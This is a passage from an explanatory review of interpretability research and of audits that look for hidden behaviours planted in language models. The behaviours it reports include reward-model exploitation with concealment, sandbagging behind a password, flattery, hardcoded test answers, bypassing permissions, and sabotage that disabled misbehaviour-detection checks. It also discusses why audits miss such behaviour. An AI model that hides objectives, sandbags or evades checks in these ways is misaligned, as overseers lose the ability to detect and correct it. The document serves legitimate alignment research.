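The explanation of a second circuit has stronger support because it predicted mistakes on new inputs. To decide whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. In ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1. If the nested list is 40 tokens long, its average falls to 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. The full, unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Adding unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat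 list caused the opposite error. The explanation still leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, though the researchers considered those they examined redundant.

### Circuits that the full model may not use

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the tests for sufficiency and necessity do not show that a circuit works the same way inside the full model. Their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values from other inputs instead of an average, and swaps values that supposedly mean the same thing.

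Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and their advantage on the third was weaker and less consistent. Drori then invented a nonsense task, writing "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. The circuit for the sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten components.

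Another task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender. Drori pruned the same model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun when both people had the same gender. The full model predicted the correct pronoun in about 81% of those sentences, so it must have used a different method from those circuits.

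As Drori says, these results count more against the pruning method than against sparse training. Drori also froze components at zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages, but the smaller circuits may have been less faithful. With components frozen at their averages, the circuit for choosing a pronoun had about 100 components. A commenter on the post suggested freezing different sets of components each time, or deliberately unfavourable ones, because a search that always freezes the same components can pick a set whose effects happen to cancel out.

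Several circuits can fit one behaviour in ordinary networks too, and a small circuit found on a narrow task mainly supports claims about similar inputs. Suppose an auditor pruned the loan network using applications from a single town. The resulting circuit might be small, sufficient and necessary for those decisions, yet omit how the network handles differences between towns. The bracket circuit supports broader claims because the researchers used it to predict errors on other inputs and then found those errors in the full model. To support a claim about open-ended inputs, an auditor would need to test many such predictions, including on inputs where parts of the network outside the circuit might determine the output.

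### Explaining single weights

Researchers can avoid choosing a task by asking when each weight matters across all the text a model might see. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) tested this on nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers of four models in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules in Python, such as "the current token is a number".

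They scored each rule by intervention. Let $L_0$ be the model's normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ its loss with the weight removed everywhere, $L_f$ its loss with the weight restored only where rule $f$ applies, and $L_{\neg f}$ its loss with the weight restored only where the rule does not apply. The two checks are

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

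Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. Restoring it only on tokens that are numbers lowers the loss to 2.0001, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it only on all other tokens lowers the loss to 2.0009, an inverse of 0.1. The rule therefore accounts for most of the weight's effect. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and inverse is at most 0.25. It must also apply to at most half of the tokens, because a rule that always applies would score perfectly on both checks without explaining anything.

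The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights with a rule that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules scored reliably well across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
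| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture and training text. The study's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12–31%, which does not match the table. Changing the language model that wrote the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but did not change the ranking of the four models.

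Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count zero weights as explained. The relevant weights for an audit are the nonzero ones, and at least 85% of those had no reliable rule describing when they matter. Even a successful rule does not describe what a weight computes. Some of the weights without a reliable rule may have a role that a short rule about nearby tokens cannot express. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token and 0.83 when they could also refer to the eight tokens before it.

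### The cost of sparsity and the bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the chip units built to multiply dense matrices. On Nvidia's H100, those units can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the other units can do only about 60 trillion. Better software could help, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

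Sparsity also makes models less capable. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. However, the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many parameters.

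To apply what they learn to existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected the two with bridges. At each step, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and another translates it back. The training objective favors accurate translation. It also favors matching the dense model's predictions in mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

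They tested this on two tasks with four-layer models. In the sparse model, they found a channel that records the type of quotation mark, calculated the change that would turn a double mark into a single one, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar change to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. As with steering in Steerling-8B, these results show only that the translated changes can influence the dense model.

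It may be possible to make a trained dense model sparse instead of training a second model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each of the dense model's weight matrices $W$ by a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads and writes only a few numbers. They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small this way and fine-tuned the remaining weights. The resulting model had about the same loss as one trained to be sparse from the start (3.44 against 3.45) and used less than 1% as many training tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training. They also applied the method to a single matrix in the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B.

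When Yan and colleagues removed the circuits they had found in their sparsely trained model, performance on two of four tasks barely fell or even improved, so those circuits were not necessary. This is only weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' results, because Yan and colleagues' model kept about 32% of its weights and they chose its circuits by a different method. Arora, Wu and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the need for sparse training in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that the neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and they used those neurons directly to trace circuits.

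Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's forum post about the work, asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for the high-level goals behind a model's important decisions. In their announcement, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues aim for one fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3. They do not propose to train the most advanced models this way. If dense models reuse the same small mechanisms, researchers would then know what to look for in them. Sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly and make the same mistake with long lists, which is some early evidence that they share mechanisms.

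Their other proposal is to build bridges only for a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take less compute, but the resulting circuits would again depend on the chosen examples. The researchers expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people may need AI to read them, and they concede that some behaviour may have no simple description. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the expense of training these models a "terrible cost". Gao also considers the need to train them specially a downside, but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

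### MoE-X

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer is a less compute-intensive way to have many neurons with few active at once. One can treat all its experts as a single wide feed-forward layer in which every neuron of an unselected expert is zero. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) builds MoE-X on this idea. The MoE-X models have eight experts per layer and run two per token.

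In a standard MoE layer, nearly all the neurons in a selected expert are active. MoE-X uses ReLU, so that many neurons output zero, and a router that favours experts likely to have few active neurons. The router estimates this number without running the expert. If an expert has $D$ neurons, and their inputs for the current token follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected number of active neurons is

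$$D\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For $D = 2{,}048$, a ratio of −1 gives about 325 active neurons and a ratio of −1.5 gives about 137, so the router prefers the second expert. In a chess model, the number of active neurons fell from about 4,091 out of 4,096 without ReLU to 313 with it, and to 166 with the new router as well. A routing log for MoE-X thus shows which experts the router expected to be least active, which need not have anything to do with the subject of the text.

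Yang and colleagues first scored readability on models trained to predict the moves in written chess games, where the true position of every piece is known. For "coverage", they found the neuron that best detects each of 768 facts about the board, such as a white knight on f3, and averaged the resulting F1 scores. "Reconstruction" measures how well one can recover the whole board using only neurons whose activation correctly indicates a piece at least 95% of the time.

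| Chess model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Standard MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, starting from a trained dense model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The dense, standard MoE and final MoE-X models predicted moves about equally well. MoE-X's advantage depends heavily on starting from trained weights, because the version trained from scratch had a lower reconstruction score than the dense model that was trained for longer. The MoE models also had four times as many neurons to pick the best detector from. Chess provides objective labels, but these scores, like probe scores, measure only correlation.

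For ordinary text, Yang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B describe each neuron from passages that activated it, then predict which new passages would activate it. The small MoE-X model scored about as well as a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, and the medium one scored better. They did not intervene on the neurons in either test.

MoE-X showed no clear loss in performance. On one set of web text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 and 18.4 for a standard MoE model. At medium size, MoE-X did better than both. However, MoE-X had an advantage over GPT-2 in this comparison, because its small version used 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 used 124 million.

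### MONET

MONET takes the opposite approach to MoE-X's eight large experts. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, gave every layer 262,144 tiny experts, hoping that each would handle a single concept. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so they built them from interchangeable halves. In one version, a layer stores 512 first halves $U_i$ and 512 second halves $V_j$, and every pair forms an expert. Leaving out constants,

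$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x), \qquad 512 \times 512 = 262{,}144,$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The router scores the two sets of halves separately and gives most halves a weight of zero. An extra training penalty pushes it to put most of the remaining weight on one half from each set, and another penalty encourages even use. In Park and colleagues' published code example, each token in "City and County of San Francisco" activates between 11 and 102 experts.

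These experts cannot be selected independently. If a routing step selects three first halves and four second halves, it activates all 12 combinations and cannot leave one out. Yang and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains MONET's low scores on their chess test. Its two versions had coverage of 0.312 and 0.283 and reconstruction of 0.528 and 0.482, all below the dense model's scores. But the test measured hidden neurons, whereas MONET's designers claim that whole experts have single meanings.

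The evidence for that claim includes lists of the tokens to which an expert responds most strongly. Park and colleagues label expert 147,040 in one model "Chemical Compounds". Its top passages mention sulphur dioxide and hypochlorous acid, but they also include comparisons of "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", where the letters do not stand for chemical elements. The expert may respond to short codes of letters and numbers, in which case the label is too narrow.

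Park and colleagues also report that, by intervening on groups of experts, they could manipulate a model's knowledge of particular subjects and languages, and reduce toxic output, without harming its general performance. This is better evidence than labels provide that the experts affect what the model does, but it does not establish that each expert in a group has a single meaning.

The design reduced performance slightly. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the better version scored 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points lower than ordinary models of similar size trained on the same amount of text. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap at the largest size was 1.7 points. Adding a sparse autoencoder to a trained model reduced performance far more. When Park and colleagues replaced the outputs of Gemma 2 2B's feed-forward layers with the autoencoders' reconstructions, its score dropped from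 57.1% to 47.3%.

A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a post by a developer building on MONET, warns that combinations of experts could carry meanings that the individual experts don't. For example, one expert alone might stand for a dog, another alone for a cat, and the two together for a bird. Each expert would then look almost monosemantic in text that rarely mentions birds. The developer, whose model allows up to 12 experts per layer for each token, plans to test whether pairs of experts that often run together carry more meanings than their separate activity would suggest.

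## Audits of models whose hidden behaviour is known, and of released models

If an auditor passes the loan network, the verdict is hard to check because nobody knows for certain what the network does. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the species that biologists study in place of humans.

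A known answer makes it possible to measure how often an audit goes wrong. Let $d$ be the share of models with a hidden behaviour in which the audit detects it, and $f$ the share of clean models that the audit wrongly flags. If a fraction $p$ of all models have a hidden behaviour, the probability that a model has one despite passing is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose one model in five has a hidden behaviour and the audit wrongly flags 10% of clean models. If the audit detects 90% of hidden behaviours, a pass lowers the probability that a model has one from 20% to about 3%. If it detects only 20% of them, a pass lowers that probability only to about 18%.

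### Networks compiled from programs

Researchers know most about a network when they have built it from a program. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A feed-forward layer writes 1 for each "x" and 0 for any other token, and an attention head averages these numbers. For "x a x b", the results are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. A method for finding circuits should return only these two components.

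Compiled networks, however, differ greatly from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that it has no superposition. They therefore trained 86 transformers that were more realistic to follow known circuits, and 85 of the circuits came from compiled programs. During training, they applied the swap test for causal abstraction and penalised the new network whenever its output after a swap differed from the known algorithm's.

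A network can pass all these swaps while components outside the intended circuit also influence its output. To prevent this, the training also swaps values in a component $V$ that the circuit leaves out. If $y_b$ is the right answer for input $b$, and $M(b; V \leftarrow s)$ is the network's output for $b$ when $V$ takes its value from another input $s$, the extra penalty is

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; M(b; V \leftarrow s)\big).$$

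Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to switch off. An earlier comparison on ordinary models had not settled which of the two was better. A shortcut that estimates the effects of interventions from gradients did poorly, but a version that averages the gradient over several points was competitive with ACDC.

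*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) extended the test set and evaluated two new methods on 16 models. The measure was roughly how often a method scored a connection in the true circuit higher than one outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. The two methods' medians were 0.946 and 0.950.

A method with such a score can still make many errors. Suppose the true circuit uses 10 of a network's 200 connections. If a true connection ranks above 95% of the other 190, then on average nine or ten false ones rank above it, about as many as the circuit has connections. The first method also scored 0.841 or lower on a quarter of the models.

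These networks are small, and each does a single task. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so nobody can calculate the same error rates for one. Researchers studying large models instead plant a behaviour without controlling which components produce it. They can check an auditor's guess about the behaviour, but they have no known correct mechanism to compare with the auditor's explanation of how the model produces it.

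### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged four human teams to uncover it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are networks that predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers use these predicted ratings to train assistants, so an assistant can learn to get high scores instead of helping the user.

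Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the training worked:

1. Researchers trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them.
2. They trained it on conversations to exploit these biases in its answers, but left out five of them.
3. They trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective.

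According to the documents, reward models also give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour. Hiding the objective was therefore one way of pursuing it. The replication, built on Llama 3.3 70B, also exploited the five biases left out of its conversation training, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Seth and Sankarapu cite the game in support of internal evidence, because teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. But the teams differed in their access to both tools and data, so the comparison cannot show how much the tools contributed.

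The game's auditing methods included sparse autoencoders and unusual prompts. One prompt made the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and 1.2% of the results revealed something about the biases. Another made it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, which worked 11.4% of the time. The sparse autoencoder's training data included the synthetic documents about the biases, an advantage that an outside auditor might not have.

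In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic later replayed the game with AI agents, which can attempt it many times without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

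In the replication, both prompting tricks almost never worked after the final training stage. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did find a sparse autoencoder feature that activated just where the model exploited a bias, for example when it recommended a film for no reason. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms. The researchers knew the objective before they looked, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have led a blind auditor to that objective.

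### AuditBench

One game with one model cannot show which tools work in general. AuditBench therefore has 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, again in two ways, either by having it imitate evasive answers alone or by penalising confessions as well.

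The auditor was an AI agent running on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool, and at the end it made ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any of the ten described the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Unusual prompting, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
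| Continuing raw text, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the hidden state | 22.3% |

The three best tools only change how the auditor questions the model. Tools that read or change internal values beat plain chat on only one of the four kinds of training, in which the model learned the behaviour from documents and then imitated evasive answers. The five internal tools averaged 46.9% there, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made little difference when the model had learned the behaviour from conversations instead. When training had also penalised confessions, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat.

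Some individual results were more favourable to the internal tools. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised the count to 8, because its features pointed the agent towards questions about regulation, but two of the helper-written prompting tools each raised it to 15. None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

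The agent often failed to use evidence it had. For a model that cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Tools could also distract the agent. The honesty direction made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then spent its time investigating these.

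A more capable agent might make better use of the internal tools, so these results do not show that the information is missing. They also do not measure false alarms, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

### Clean models among the suspects

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute had auditors look for sandbagging, which means hiding a capability during a test. A red team prepared five models, including three that did not sandbag. The other two performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team also gave models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

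The auditors had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. Guessing at random would have got two or three right on average.

The probes did better than studying transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them. The auditors could not tell which signals to trust, partly because they had no good way to calibrate the probes on these models.

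In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed one the auditors had missed. But it also improved some honest models, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for removing sandbagging, even though it is less reliable for detecting it. A developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether the model was sandbagging or the training improved an honest one.

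The game can't provide precise error rates because it had only one team of auditors and so few models. Its main lesson for the loan auditor is that a test set needs clean networks with odd but harmless features, such as one based on the length of a shop's name.

### Recovering a decision rule

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these tests to the lender's claim. Each of its 720 models receives ten named facts and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, using a planted rule that depends on one to four of those facts. An AI auditor sees ten decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then must state the rule and predict further decisions.

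Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to explain them falsely, and some to give no explanation. This matters because a tool may appear useful only when the auditor neglected to ask a good question. Reading the truthful explanations gave an accuracy of 81.8%, better than any internal tool, but accuracy on the models that explained themselves falsely fell from 75.0% without the explanations to 73.1% with them.

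The results below are for models that gave no explanation. The F1 score measures how well the auditor identified the facts that the rule uses.

| What the auditor received | Accuracy of predictions | F1 for the facts used |
|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 63.2% |
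| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

The gradient methods helped because they measure how the decision responds to each fact. The other tools mostly detected which facts were present in the text, whether or not they affected the decision. Sparse autoencoder signals were no better than chance at separating the facts the rule used from those it ignored.

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much any tool can add. Let $I$ be the information that its output provides about a new decision, beyond what the auditor already knows. The best achievable accuracy can then rise by at most

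$$\sqrt{I/2},$$

where $I$ is in nats (0.69 nats make one bit). If a tool provides 0.005 nats, it can improve accuracy by no more than five percentage points, however clever the auditor. A tool that describes the text in detail but reveals nothing new about the decision cannot improve accuracy at all.

Even the best method could not have confirmed the lender's claim. For rules that used four facts, its F1 score was 56.7%, so the auditor often missed relevant facts or named irrelevant ones. The auditor in this test also had labelled facts and knew that few of them mattered. An auditor looking for clues to someone's area in the loan network would have neither advantage.

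### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

The main objection to these tests is that researchers plant behaviours through brief, narrow training, which may leave unusually clear traces. A behaviour that develops during ordinary training could be spread more widely through the network. If so, an audit's success rate on planted behaviours would overstate how well it works on naturally developed ones.

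*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere, 2026) compared 61 small models trained by seven methods. The training method strongly affected how easily tools could detect a behaviour, and large differences remained between models that displayed the behaviour equally strongly. One of the more realistic methods mixed the planted examples into the model's normal later-stage training. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than those trained on the behaviour separately afterwards.

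Zhong and colleagues reply that failures on planted behaviours are still informative, because a tool that cannot recover a simple rule from a small model is unlikely to succeed on a harder case. This is reasonable as long as the planted case is easier, but planting a behaviour sometimes damages a model and makes it harder to read.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found signs of such damage in 80 of the *Pando* models. A classifier could easily tell their written reasoning from the original model's, and their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original's. Planting the same rules again by preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers, repaired much of the damage. The models whose general abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state partway through the network into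 scores for the next token.

The same pattern appeared in 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, where the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Although these are correlations and both collections consist of small models, they mean that a tool's failure on a planted behaviour might be partly due to the training.

As a remedy, Wang, Bau and Wallace blend the trained weights $W_t$ with the original weights $W_0$:

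$$W = (1-q)W_0 + qW_t.$$

Raising $q$ strengthens the planted behaviour but moves the model further from the original. They advise researchers to check both effects before using a model to test tools.

Another response is to study behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, searched ordinary conversations for surprising behaviour and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

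These experiments provide a known answer to a narrower question, whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues asked AI agents to predict this from the conversation. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in plain language. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, but here none improved the predictions. This held for agents running on models from each of three companies.

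The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The output of one plain-language tool included an explicit statement of the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agents could not intervene on the model, because that would have been close to running the experiment itself. The result is therefore evidence against reading activations as a way to find causes, but it does not test activation patching. Many of the behaviours were also simple mistakes whose likely causes were visible in the conversation, so the tools could add little.

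### Internal evidence about released models

Anthropic often uses tools of this kind in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In a blog post about their study, Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, discuss two conclusions from recent cards. One is that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The other is that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior".

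The first conclusion is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it considered the bypass illegitimate. Reading activations does not test this causal claim. Researchers would have to change the prompt or the activations so that the bypass seemed illegitimate to the model, and see whether it still went ahead. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it is often difficult to design an experiment that changes only this. The second conclusion is uncertain because researchers often take such readings after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive.

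Most of the case studies in system cards also do not compare the internal evidence with what a reader could infer from the transcript alone, so it is unclear how much that evidence added. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable, especially when a tool's output includes a concept such as concealment without prompting, but they would treat causal claims as only suggestive. They do not report that either reading changed a decision about a model's release.

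Outside evaluators could not easily check these conclusions. Organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research test some models before release under voluntary agreements, but they cannot repeat an analysis of a model's activations with the mostly behavioural access that Seth and Sankarapu describe.

Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Opus 4 also involved interpretability tools, which its investigator agent could use, but its best-known findings came from conversations. A separate agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and surfaced behaviours described in the system card, including a tendency towards what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state.

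Anthropic has since tested its pre-release audit, using only behavioural evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and added two versions without this training. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations per model, and a researcher who did not know which models had been trained to sabotage had two hours to judge them.

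The researcher identified all five correctly and wrote of the saboteurs that he "would try hard to block broad deployment". In this test, behavioural evidence alone would have been enough to influence a decision about release. The automated reports exposed only one saboteur. Individual conversations contained evidence against the other two, but the averages and summaries didn't show it.

The saboteurs had no training in concealment, which makes the result less surprising. One disabled the checks in a program for detecting misbehaviour by AI models, and another mentioned its secret goal in its reasoning. In the sandbagging game, where the red team tried to fool the auditors, studying behaviour mostly led to wrong answers. Catching these saboteurs therefore does not show that an audit would catch models that hide their sabotage carefully.

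### Testing a readable architecture

None of these tests compared a readable architecture with an ordinary one. AuditBench used Llama and Qwen models, *Pando* used Gemma, and the sandbagging game used Llama. No auditor had a routing ledger or a concept layer. A blind comparison of the two kinds of architecture would give more direct evidence than any of these tests about whether architecture makes a network easier to audit.

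Researchers could run a blind audit with existing designs, such as SA-MoE and the ordinary models that Javat and Kazakov trained for comparison. They could plant the same behaviours in both types, add clean models of each, and give them all to auditors who do not know which models are clean. The auditors of the ordinary models should get the best general tools, such as gradient methods, so that the test compares SA-MoE's ledger with those tools and not just with chatting to the model.

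If auditors succeed 35% of the time on ordinary models and 50% on readable ones, an experiment would need about 170 independent audits of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI agents make that number feasible; AuditBench included 896 audits for each tool. Repeated audits of one model are not fully independent, so the experiment would also need many different models.

They would also have to check that the planted behaviours were equally strong in both architectures and had done equal damage, since either difference could make one architecture look more readable. A separate red team should try to hide behaviours in the parts of the network that the ledger does not cover. If auditors did well only when the behaviour passed through the ledger, a developer could easily hide a behaviour by keeping it out of the ledger.
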